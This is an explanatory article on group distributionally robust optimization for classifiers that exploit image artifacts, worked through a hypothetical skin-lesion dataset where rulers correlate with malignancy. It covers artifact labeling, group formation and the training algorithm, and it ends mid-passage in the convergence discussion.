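# Group distributionally robust optimization with artifact-defined groups

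## Background: a classifier that relies on an artifact, and the groups that reveal it

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) is a way of training a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training lowers the model's average error over all training examples. Group DRO takes examples already divided into groups and lowers the error on the group where the model currently does worst. It suits cases where a model does well overall but badly on a small, identifiable kind of example.

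An artifact is something in an image that is not part of what the classifier should recognize. In a photograph of a skin lesion, it might be a ruler beside the lesion, an ink mark, a colored patch on the skin, or the dark corners that some lenses leave. If doctors measure suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones, rulers will appear mostly in pictures of cancer, and a network can classify many images correctly by detecting rulers. Group DRO and several simpler methods that use the same groups can retrain such a network to depend less on the artifact.

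### Ordinary training and shortcuts

The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Take $N$ training images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, and a network with weights $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for each image, small when the network puts a high probability on the correct class and large when it puts a high probability on a wrong one. (The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.) ERM looks for the weights with the lowest mean loss:

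$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Every image has the same weight in this mean, so a kind of image that makes up 1% of the training set supplies 1% of the terms, however badly the network does on it. ERM also assumes that the images the model is later used on come from the same distribution as the training images (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016, *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*). Artifacts tend to break this assumption, because another hospital may put a ruler beside every lesion or beside none.

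*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token on its scans. It could then make reasonably good predictions from each hospital's pneumonia rate while learning little about pneumonia itself.

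The usual check, a random split into training and test sets, does not catch this because the test set has the same tokens in the same places. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate the classes by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on images generated the same way can show which of these rules the network has learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

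It is less clear why a network learns the shortcut instead of the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is easier to learn, and borrow the phrase "Principle of Least Effort" from linguistics. That explanation alone nearly restates the question, but they also list what affects how easy a rule is to learn: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization method. For example, cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. They also warn that collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes the shortcut.

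### The ruler data set

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 images of skin lesions, 9,000 benign and 1,000 malignant. A ruler appears in 90% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones.

| | No ruler | Ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Malignant | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,200 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

A rule that calls a lesion malignant if there is a ruler in the picture, and benign otherwise, correctly classifies the 8,100 benign images without a ruler and the 900 malignant images with one, for an accuracy of 90%. It misclassifies every benign lesion with a ruler and every malignant lesion without one. A rule that calls everything benign is also 90% accurate, because it gets all 9,000 benign images right, but it misses every cancer.

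The tie arises because exactly half of the 1,800 images with a ruler are malignant, so a rule's accuracy is the same whichever class it gives them. Using the ruler can still greatly reduce the loss, which is what ERM minimizes. If a network uses only the fact that 10% of lesions are malignant, it does best by giving every image a 0.10 probability of malignancy, for a mean cross-entropy of 0.325 (with natural logarithms). A network that can detect only rulers does best by predicting 0.50 for images with a ruler and 0.012 for the rest, which lowers the mean cross-entropy by about 45%, to 0.179.

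The 0.179 is very unevenly spread. The mean loss is 0.012 on benign images without a ruler, 0.69 on all images with one, and 4.41 on malignant images without one. That last figure is about 360 times the first, but it applies to only 1% of the images, so it adds just 0.044 to the mean. (A real network would also pick up something from the lesion itself, so its losses would be lower than these.)

### Groups, and three ways to measure accuracy

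Each cell of the table is a group, made up of all images that share a class and an artifact label. The artifact label records whether an image contains the artifact, so two classes give four groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form groups the same way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with one group for each combination of class and attribute.

A minority group is one that contradicts the usual pairing of artifact and class. In the ruler data set, the minority groups are the benign lesions with a ruler and the malignant lesions without one. Minority groups are usually small, but they are not defined by size. For example, the benign lesions with a ruler are a minority group and the malignant lesions with a ruler are not, yet there are 900 of each.

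Three measures summarize how a classifier does on such data.

- Average accuracy is the accuracy over all test images in their natural proportions.
- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies measured separately in each group.
- Group-balanced accuracy is the plain mean of the group accuracies, so that a group of 100 counts as much as a group of 8,100. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 data sets, call it "adjusted accuracy".

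| Accuracy (%) | Malignant if ruler | Always benign |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler | 100 | 100 |
| Benign, ruler | 0 | 100 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 0 | 0 |
| Malignant, ruler | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 90 | 90 |
| Group-balanced | 50 | 50 |
| Worst-group | 0 | 0 |

Any fixed rule that uses only the ruler, or always gives the same answer, is right on exactly two of the four groups, so both columns end in 50 and 0. Both rules have higher average accuracy than a classifier that judges the lesion and is right 85% of the time in every group.

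The ruler rule's failure is clear only when the images are split by both diagnosis and the presence of a ruler. Medical studies often report results by diagnosis, as sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly cleared). The ruler rule finds 900 of 1,000 cancers and clears 8,100 of 9,000 benign lesions, so both figures are 90% and nothing looks wrong. The same check exposes the always-benign rule, since its sensitivity is zero. Splitting the images by ruler alone gives both rules 50% accuracy with a ruler and 98.8% without. The 50% suggests a problem, but this split hides the cancers without a ruler, all of which both rules miss.

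Average accuracy depends on what the test set contains, and some test sets do not have natural proportions. In that case one can measure each group separately and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do for one of their data sets. Worst-group accuracy has a blind spot of its own. Yang and colleagues found that it generally rises and falls with group-balanced accuracy, but that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. (Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that really belong to it, so a low value for the malignant class means many false alarms.)

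### Where the method came from, and its test beds

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss under the worst of a set of possible test distributions. Hu and colleagues studied a version in which the worst case could put extra weight on any individual example, and proved that for classification it still produces a classifier fitted to the training distribution. To fix this, they had the user sort the training data into groups and let only the proportions of the groups change. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) similarly trained a language model for the worst mixture of topics. Sagawa and colleagues then applied group-wise training to large neural networks, with groups defined by combinations of class and a misleading attribute.

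They used three data sets that have since become standard. A fourth collection, of skin images, is closer to the ruler problem. Sagawa and colleagues measured the accuracies in the table below after ERM training with standard settings, and the sizes of the largest groups come from Yang and colleagues.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
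| Largest group | 3,498 | 71,629 | 67,376 |
| Smallest group | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 1,387 (blond men) | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
| ERM average accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| ERM worst-group accuracy | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |

**Waterbirds** is a composite that Sagawa and colleagues made themselves. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water or land backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background plays the part of the artifact. Because they controlled the pasting, they could split each class equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. Without that, the rare groups would have been too small to measure. (A test set of 1,000 images with the ruler data's proportions would hold ten malignant lesions without a ruler, and a single mistake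 would move that group's accuracy by ten points.)

**CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and the misleading attribute is gender, since few of the men are blond. A network can use gender as a shortcut just as it can use a ruler, though gender is hardly an artifact in the same sense.

**MultiNLI** is a text data set. Each example has two sentences, and the model must predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the data, and their contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Crossing the three classes with the presence or absence of these words gives six groups. The data set is used alongside the other two because the methods for images apply to it unchanged.

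The smallest groups make up between 0.7% and 1.2% of the training data, so the ruler data set, at 1%, is typical in that respect. The number of images in the smallest group is a poor predictor of ERM's accuracy on that group, though. CelebA has about 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, yet its worst-group accuracy is 19 points lower. In all three cases, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9% on the training data, and the failures appeared on new images.

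The fourth collection is the ISIC Archive, a growing public collection of dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions). It has no standard set of groups. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) used 2,594 images of melanomas, moles and seborrheic keratoses (a harmless growth) from the archive's 2018 challenge. They labeled the images by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches.

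There is good reason to suspect shortcuts in these images. In an earlier study, Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which a black box hid the lesion and at least 70% of the image. The networks still reached an area under the ROC curve of 71.1%. This is the chance that a network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. When the researchers also replaced the remaining background with an average image, the figure dropped to 59.8%. They also found that networks could easily detect the artifacts, even with 90% of the pixels covered.

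However, the correlations between the seven artifacts and malignancy were modest. In the ruler data set, the correlation between ruler and malignancy is about 0.62, so the invented clinic has a cruder problem than this part of the archive. Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Several weak correlations may add up to a strong bias, or the bias may come from differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see in the images. They think the second is more probable. If so, it limits any method that relies on artifact labels, because people cannot label artifacts they have not noticed.

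## Labeling the artifact and forming the groups

Group DRO needs an artifact label for every training image. Before anyone labels 10,000 images, the clinic should decide whether it wants the classifier to ignore rulers.

### Deciding whether the artifact is spurious

In the ruler data set, the odds that a lesion is malignant are 1 to 1 if the picture contains a ruler and 1 to 81 if it does not. Some of that difference may be real information about the lesion. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) describes rulers as tools that dermatologists put in the picture to measure lesions. If a doctor measures mostly the lesions that look worrying, the presence of a ruler reflects that judgment, which may well be right.

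Whether the classifier should use the trace depends on where it will run. If it gives doctors a second opinion, a prediction based on the ruler only repeats the doctor's own suspicion. If patients photograph their own moles, there will be no rulers and the classifier will miss most cancers. It may make sense to leave the correlation alone if the classifier stays in the same clinic, the doctors keep placing rulers as they do now, and nobody needs its predictions to be independent of theirs. In that case, retraining would discard useful information.

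*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. The classes are pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and no finding, and the artifact is any medical device in the scan, such as a chest tube. About 96% of the training and validation scans with pneumothorax show a device, compared with 1.3% of the scans with no finding. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects tubes mostly finds patients who have already been diagnosed.

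Lesion size is harder to classify as a legitimate feature or an artifact. Bissoto and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that dermatologists legitimately use size, but that photographers follow no common scale, so size in the image means little. A ruler supplies the scale, and a network could in principle use it as a doctor does. But ordinary training does little to teach a network to read the markings when the ruler's mere presence is so informative.

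### Choosing which artifacts to label

The table below covers the seven artifacts that Bissoto and colleagues labeled in 2020. At the time, they called the artifacts' correlations with diagnosis modest. The correlations in the table come from their 2022 study, which used 12,360 training images from the 2019 ISIC challenge. A positive value means the artifact is more common in melanomas. The other columns come from the 2020 study and give the AUC (area under the ROC curve) of a classifier trained to detect each artifact. They tested it on the ISIC images and on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with no gel borders or patches.

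| Artifact | Correlation with melanoma | Detector AUC, ISIC (%) | Detector AUC, Atlas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 0.14 | 98.2 | 70.3 |
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 95.6 | 86.0 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 85.3 | 79.5 |
| Ink markings | 0.02 | 97.8 | 75.7 |
| Gel borders | 0.00 | 93.4 | – |
| Hair | −0.10 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Patches | −0.14 | 98.2 | – |

How much the classifier's accuracy changes when an artifact is present is a better guide to which artifacts to label than the size of the artifact's correlation. Ink's correlation is close to zero, yet Bissoto and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2019 challenge in which ink markings particularly harmed the top models' melanoma classification.

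Suspicion is also an unreliable guide to which artifact to label. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, counted artifacts in 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign ISIC images. Rulers appeared in 287 malignant and 211 benign images. Frames, a category that includes dark corners and black borders, appeared in 251 malignant and 57 benign images. Frames were more strongly associated with malignancy in this sample, so they would be the better artifact to start with, even for someone who first suspected rulers.

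### Labeling by hand

The most direct way to get artifact labels is for a person to look at the images. Mikołajczyk and colleagues had one trained person label 6,000 real and synthetic images to study whether generative networks reproduce the artifacts in their training images. The labeler had worked on the biases of the ISIC collection for more than four years. The categories were hair, frames, rulers and "other". Rulers of any shape or color counted, even if only partly visible, and "other" included artifacts such as gel bubbles, ink and dust.

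To check the labels, the researchers measured agreement between annotators on a small subsample. The mean Cohen's kappa was over 70%. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 18% of the clinic's images as containing a ruler, which is the true rate. Chance agreement is then $p_e = 0.18^2 + 0.82^2 = 0.705$, so a kappa of 0.70 means they agree on about 91% of the images. They would still disagree on nearly 900 of 10,000 images, about as many as the clinic has of benign lesions with a ruler. Agreement in the study was highest for rulers and lowest for "other", which is a good reason to avoid catch-all categories.

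At ten seconds an image, labeling the whole ruler data set by hand would take about 28 hours. The clinic already knows the diagnoses, so it can label only the 1,000 malignant images by hand. This takes under three hours and finds all 100 malignant lesions without a ruler, which are the most valuable to identify. Software can then label the benign images, where mistakes matter less.

### Training a detector for the artifact

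A few thousand hand labels are enough to train a network to detect common artifacts. For the 2022 study, Bissoto and colleagues took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned one copy per artifact on the 2,594 hand-labeled ISIC images. They then used these detectors to label the much larger 2019 collection.

As the table above shows, such detectors can work well on one dataset and much worse on another. The ruler detector's AUC fell from 98.2% on ISIC images to 70.3% on the Atlas, probably in part because the Atlas has a different style of ruler. A clinic that adds images from a second hospital should hand-label a sample of them before relying on its detector for those images.

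Even a good detector's errors affect the minority groups most. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, whether or not an image contains a ruler. Among the malignant images, it misses the ruler in 45 of the 900 that have one and correctly labels 95 of the 100 that don't. The group it labels "malignant without ruler" then has 140 images, and 32% of them contain a ruler. Similarly, 405 of the 1,260 images it labels "benign with ruler" have no ruler.

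Real detectors also tend to be worse than average on the rarest group, because they have seen so few examples of it. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a network to label gender in CelebA from 5% of the validation set, which contained eight blond men. It was right for 96.3% of blond women and 68.7% of blond men. They then trained the network on its own confident guesses for unlabeled images, a technique called pseudo-labeling. Accuracy rose in the other three groups but fell to 67.8% for blond men, since the confident guesses covered 45,897 non-blond women and only 712 blond men. To correct this, they set a separate confidence threshold for each group so that all groups supplied roughly the same number of images. That raised accuracy on blond men to 75.7%, although accuracy on non-blond women fell from 92.2% to 83.3%.

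Errors like these weaken the training that follows. Keeping the detector's uncertainty can reduce their effect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) trains a classifier on a small labeled set to estimate each image's probability of belonging to each group, then uses these probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels in a modified Group DRO.

### Labeling by the nearest prototype

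Nadir and colleagues get by with far fewer labels and train no detector. Their procedure, with two classes and one artifact, goes as follows.

1. An expert picks 10 images from each of the four groups, which makes 20 with the artifact and 20 without.
2. A pretrained image encoder turns every image into a vector $\mathbf{z}$. The researchers used CLIP for ordinary photographs and BiomedCLIP, its biomedical counterpart, for medical images.
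3. The mean of the 20 vectors for each artifact label $s$ becomes that label's prototype, $\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(s)}$.
4. Each remaining image $j$ gets the label whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to its vector:

$$\hat{s}_j = \arg\max_{s} \; \frac{\mathbf{z}_j \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(s)}}{\|\mathbf{z}_j\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(s)}\|}$$

The equal split across classes in the first step matters because if all the example images with a ruler were malignant, the ruler prototype would also capture what malignant lesions look like, and the procedure would tend to find rulers on cancers. On Waterbirds, choosing more than 10 images per group made little difference to the final classifier.

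The resulting labels had an AUC of 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert and 80.9% for rulers in the 2020 ISIC collection. The trained ruler detector had a much higher AUC of 98.2%, but on different images. Nadir and colleagues cropped their images to the center, which may have cut off some rulers. They also published the true size of each group in the training and validation data, along with the sizes based on their predicted labels.

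| Group | True size | Predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| **CheXpert** | | |
| No finding, no device | 17,271 | 17,148 |
| No finding, device | 221 | 344 |
| Pneumothorax, no device | 690 | 307 |
| Pneumothorax, device | 16,018 | 16,401 |
| **ISIC 2020** | | |
| Benign, no ruler | 22,617 | 21,683 |
| Benign, ruler | 3,264 | 4,198 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 352 | 307 |
| Malignant, ruler | 114 | 159 |

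In CheXpert, at least 383 of the 690 scans with pneumothorax and no device have the wrong label, even though the similarity scores have an excellent AUC. AUC measures only how well the scores rank the images, and large groups dominate it. Labeling also requires a cut-off, which the nearest-prototype rule puts wherever the two similarities are equal. A clinic could probably do better by hand-labeling a few dozen images of each class near the cut-off and moving it accordingly.

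### Labeling by similarity to a concept set

The images that define the artifact can come from outside the clinic's own data. *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, uses such images in a method called Concept DRO, which starts from an ordinary ERM classifier. For Waterbirds, the researchers had an image generator produce 50 pictures of land backgrounds and 50 of water, with prompts such as "A photo of bamboo trees". They extracted features for all 100 from the ERM classifier's second-to-last layer and fitted a linear classifier to separate land from water. The weights of this linear classifier form a vector that points toward "land" in feature space.

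The method then computes the cosine similarity between that vector and the features of each training image. It fits two bell curves to the scores (a Gaussian mixture model) and labels images in the higher-scoring curve as having a land background. The labels had an average precision of 76.3% and recall of 83.9% on Waterbirds, and about 78% for both on CelebA. They are less accurate than the best labels above, but Group DRO trained on them reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.9% with the true labels.

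The method suits a classifier already known to rely on an artifact, because such a classifier's features should separate images with the artifact from those without. The main risk is a badly chosen concept set. When the researchers used vague prompts, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 53.1%, which is below the 62.6% they measured for ERM. The number of images mattered less, and 40 in total were enough for competitive results. The researchers did not test Concept DRO on medical images, and it is unclear how well an image generator would draw a dermatologist's ruler. Real photographs of skin with and without a ruler seem a safer choice. (Clustering the heatmaps that show which pixels drove each prediction is yet another source of labels.)

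### Crossing the artifact with the class

Once every image has an artifact label, the simplest grouping would be two groups, with and without a ruler. This turns out to be too coarse, as the odds ratio shows. It is the odds of malignancy with a ruler divided by the odds without one:

$$\frac{900 / 900}{100 / 8{,}100} = 81$$

Group DRO and reweighting both work by changing how much each group counts. If the ruler images count five times as much as before, both numbers in the top fraction rise fivefold and the ratio is still 81. Weighting the two classes differently does not change the ratio either, so a ruler remains just as strong a sign of cancer whether the clinic groups images by ruler or by class. With all four groups, the weights can make every cell count equally, and the ratio becomes 1.

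With two groups, the classifier has to learn about the lesion to do well on the images with a ruler, because half of them are malignant and half benign. But it can still rely on the ruler, examining the lesion when there is one and answering "benign" when there is not. Predicting a 1.2% probability of malignancy for every image without a ruler gives a mean loss of only 0.066 on those images, so Group DRO would put its weight on the ruler images and do nothing about the cancers in images without one.

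The smallest group need not be a minority group. In the 2020 ISIC data above, rulers appear on 24% of malignant lesions and 13% of benign ones, so a ruler is weak evidence of cancer. Malignant lesions with a ruler fit that correlation, but there are only 114 of them because cancers are rare. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, whether the cause is the artifact or class imbalance, so some of the added weight in this data will address class imbalance rather than the ruler.

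### Several artifacts, and when to merge groups

With $k$ artifacts and two classes there are $2^{k+1}$ groups, so the seven artifacts give 256. Bissoto et al. (2022) used this full division for Group DRO, and over 90 of the groups contained training images. They believe the fine division made the method less sensitive to its settings, but they did not compare it with a coarser one.

Small groups shrink fast. Suppose that ink marks appear on 10% of the clinic's images, independently of everything else. Only 10 of the 100 malignant lesions without a ruler would have one. If dark corners also appear on 10%, a single image would have both. Some groups in a scheme like this will be empty, which needs separate treatment, and others will be too small for anyone to measure accuracy on them. The clinic then has to merge groups, and a few rules help:

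- Merge only within a class. Merging benign and malignant lesions with a ruler brings back the two-group version and its odds ratio of 81.
- Merge artifacts only if they point toward the same class. Rulers and dark corners are both more common on melanomas, so "ruler or dark corner" makes a reasonable label. Rulers and patches have correlations of 0.14 and −0.14. Under a label of "any artifact" the two would largely cancel out, and the classifier could go on using both.
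- Leave out an artifact if the classifier's accuracy does not depend on it.
- Keep separate labels in the records, and merge only for training.

Nam and colleagues followed the last rule with CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. A comment can mention several of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, so the groups overlap. For training, the researchers merged the eight identity labels into one that records whether a comment mentions any identity. For testing, they kept the eight labels separate, which would show if a model did well on the merged group but failed on one identity within it.

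### Splitting the data by patient

The clinic should divide its images into training, validation and test sets before training, and it should assign whole patients to each set. Nadir and colleagues show four X-rays of one patient that look much the same except for whether there is a collapsed lung or a chest tube. If some of these are in the training set and others in the test set, a network can score well by recognizing the patient. The researchers therefore split all their medical data by patient. For cross-validation they used StratifiedGroupKFold, a function in the scikit-learn library that keeps each patient's images together while keeping the proportions of the strata as even as it can. The "group" in its name refers to the patient, and the artifact groups are used as the strata. Lesion numbers or folder names may serve when there are no patient identifiers.

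The test set needs labels from a person, even if software labels the rest of the data. Suppose the clinic labels its test images with the detector that is right 95% of the time. About 32% of the images the detector puts in the "malignant without ruler" group will contain a ruler. A classifier that relies entirely on rulers would then appear to be about 32% accurate on that group, although its true accuracy there is zero. Nadir and colleagues used predicted labels for training and validation but true labels for testing.

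How to divide the images into training, validation and test sets depends on the rarest group. If a test set of 1,000 images has only ten malignant lesions without a ruler, and the true accuracy on them is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 13 percentage points. Small test groups are common in real data. For example, the 2020 ISIC test set of 6,345 images that Nadir and colleagues used has only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler. The clinic might instead reserve 30 of its 100 images of malignant lesions without a ruler for testing and 20 for validation. This would reduce the standard error to about 7 points, but leave only 50 images for training in the group where they are scarcest.

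Cross-validation gets around this but takes more computation. The clinic divides its patients into five parts and trains five models, testing each on the part left out of its training. All 100 images are then used for testing, and the standard error falls to about 4 points. The resulting estimate describes the training procedure rather than any one of the five models.

The clinic must also keep the reserved patients out of every earlier step. The classifier in which it first found the ruler problem was probably trained on most of the clinic's images, so its accuracy on them doesn't show how well it works on new patients. The clinic should train it again on the new training set before using its features for concept vectors or retraining. It should also train the artifact detector only on images from training patients, and take the 40 example images used to build a set of prototypes from the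 same patients.

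## The Group DRO objective and its training algorithm

Once the clinic has labeled its images and divided them into groups, it can replace ERM's average loss with the loss of the worst group. Training a network on this objective takes some care because the worst group can change as the network learns.

### From mixtures of groups to the largest group loss

Suppose a partly trained classifier has a mean loss of 0.05 on benign lesions without a ruler, 0.6 on benign lesions with one, 1.2 on malignant lesions without one and 0.15 on malignant lesions with one. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the mean loss on group $g$, which has $n_g$ training images:

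$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The mean loss over a set of images depends on what fraction of the set comes from each group. The table below shows this for five possible test sets.

| Test set | Benign, no ruler | Benign, ruler | Malignant, no ruler | Malignant, ruler | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own proportions | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.120 |
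| Hospital that never uses rulers | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Equal groups | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| Hospital that always uses rulers | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.555 |
| Only malignant lesions without a ruler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.200 |

Each row is a mixture of the same four groups. Sagawa and colleagues define the set of possible test distributions as all such mixtures. If $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$ and there are $m$ groups, the set contains every $Q = \sum_g q_g P_g$ whose weights $q_g$ are at least zero and add up to 1. The possible weight vectors form the probability simplex $\Delta_m$, which for four groups is a tetrahedron with one corner for each group.

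The goal is the lowest loss under the worst of these mixtures:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

For any one network, the group losses are fixed numbers and the sum is a weighted average of them. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_g q_g \max_{g'} L_{g'}(\theta) \;=\; \max_{g'} L_{g'}(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the worst group, which is a corner of the simplex. (This is a case of a general rule that a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner.) The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a comparison of four numbers, and the Group DRO objective is

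$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The clinic will probably never see a test set of only cancers without rulers. But a network with a loss of at most 0.3 on every group also has a loss of at most 0.3 on every row of the table and on any other mixture of the groups, so no one has to guess the proportions in advance.

The group enters only the loss. The network receives the image alone, so nobody has to label rulers once the classifier is in use.

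### Why not guard against every nearby distribution

Earlier work on distributionally robust optimization typically used a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. A common measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A divergence ball needs no group labels, which would save the clinic a lot of work.

The drawback is that the ball also contains irrelevant distributions. Of the clinic's 10,000 images, 100 show malignant lesions without a ruler, and the uniform distribution over those 100 has a KL divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ from the training distribution. A ball large enough to include it also includes the uniform distribution over any other 100 images, such as the 100 blurriest photographs or 100 images with the wrong diagnosis. Training then concentrates on whichever images have the highest loss,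 some of which are hard for reasons unrelated to rulers. Sagawa and colleagues describe large balls as too pessimistic for this reason, while very small ones act only as a mild regularizer.

In Group DRO, all images in a group share one weight. The four group weights add up to 1, so the worst case depends on only three independent numbers, compared with 9,999 if each of 10,000 images had its own weight. Training can therefore account for test sets very unlike the training set without accounting for implausible ones, as long as the groups describe the shift that occurs.

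### The online algorithm

Minimizing the largest group loss directly means measuring every group's loss, finding the worst group and taking a gradient step on it. Each step then requires a pass over the whole training set. Measuring the losses on a small batch takes less computation, but noise can make the wrong group look worst, and the chosen group may keep changing. The earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

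Their own algorithm keeps the weights $q$ from step to step and shifts them gradually toward the groups with high loss. It needs two step sizes, $\eta_q$ for the group weights and $\eta_\theta$ for the network. After choosing starting values for $q$ and $\theta$, it repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw an image $(x, y)$ from it.
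2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss on the image, and leave the other weights alone:

$$q'_g = q_g^{(t-1)} \exp\!\big(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta^{(t-1)}; (x,y))\big)$$

3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

$$q^{(t)} = q' \Big/ \sum_{g'} q'_{g'}$$

4. Take a gradient step on the network, scaled by the group's new weight:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta_\theta\, q_g^{(t)}\, \nabla \ell(\theta^{(t-1)}; (x,y))$$

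The second step is an exponentiated-gradient update, a form of gradient ascent. The derivative of $\sum_g q_g L_g$ with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g$, so ascent raises the weight more for groups with higher loss. Ordinary gradient ascent would add a multiple of the loss, which could take the weights outside the simplex. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1 again.

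When a batch contains images from every group, the algorithm can update all the weights at once, using each group's mean loss. The table shows one such update for the ruler data, with equal starting weights and $\eta_q = 0.1$.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Factor $e^{0.1 \times \text{loss}}$ | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler | 0.05 | 0.250 | 1.005 | 0.251 | 0.239 |
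| Benign, ruler | 0.60 | 0.250 | 1.062 | 0.265 | 0.252 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 1.20 | 0.250 | 1.127 | 0.282 | 0.268 |
| Malignant, ruler | 0.15 | 0.250 | 1.015 | 0.254 | 0.241 |
| Sum | | 1 | | 1.052 | 1 |

The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, with the new weights held fixed:

$$0.239\,L_1 + 0.252\,L_2 + 0.268\,L_3 + 0.241\,L_4 \approx 0.521$$

This is only slightly more than the 0.500 that equal weights would give, but the change builds up. If the losses stayed the same, the malignant lesions without a ruler would have 45% of the weight after 10 updates and about 95% after 50.

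### Choosing the step size for the group weights

Repeated multiplication means that each weight depends on the total of all the losses its group has had so far:

$$q_g^{(t)} \propto q_g^{(0)} \exp\!\Big(\eta_q \sum_{s=1}^{t} L_g^{(s)}\Big)$$

The weights therefore react with a delay. Suppose that after those 50 updates the loss on malignant lesions without a ruler falls to 0.2, while the loss on benign lesions with a ruler stays at 0.6. The second group now has the higher loss, but its total loss over past updates is 30, compared with 60 for the first group. This gap shrinks by 0.4 per update, so the two weights become equal after another 75 updates.

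A larger step size does not shorten this delay, because it scales both totals equally, but it does make the weights respond more sharply to a given difference between them. With $\eta_q = 1$, a single update would put 45% of the weight on the malignant lesions without a ruler. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the same shift would take 100 updates, more than one pass through the data in batches of 128. A very large step size makes the weight jump between groups again, and a very small one keeps the group weights nearly equal throughout training.

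### What the convergence result covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss under certain conditions. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the network weights over $T$ steps. The error $\varepsilon_T$ is the worst-group loss at $\bar\theta$ minus the lowest worst-group loss that any permitted weights can reach. If the loss is convex in the weights and never negative, then

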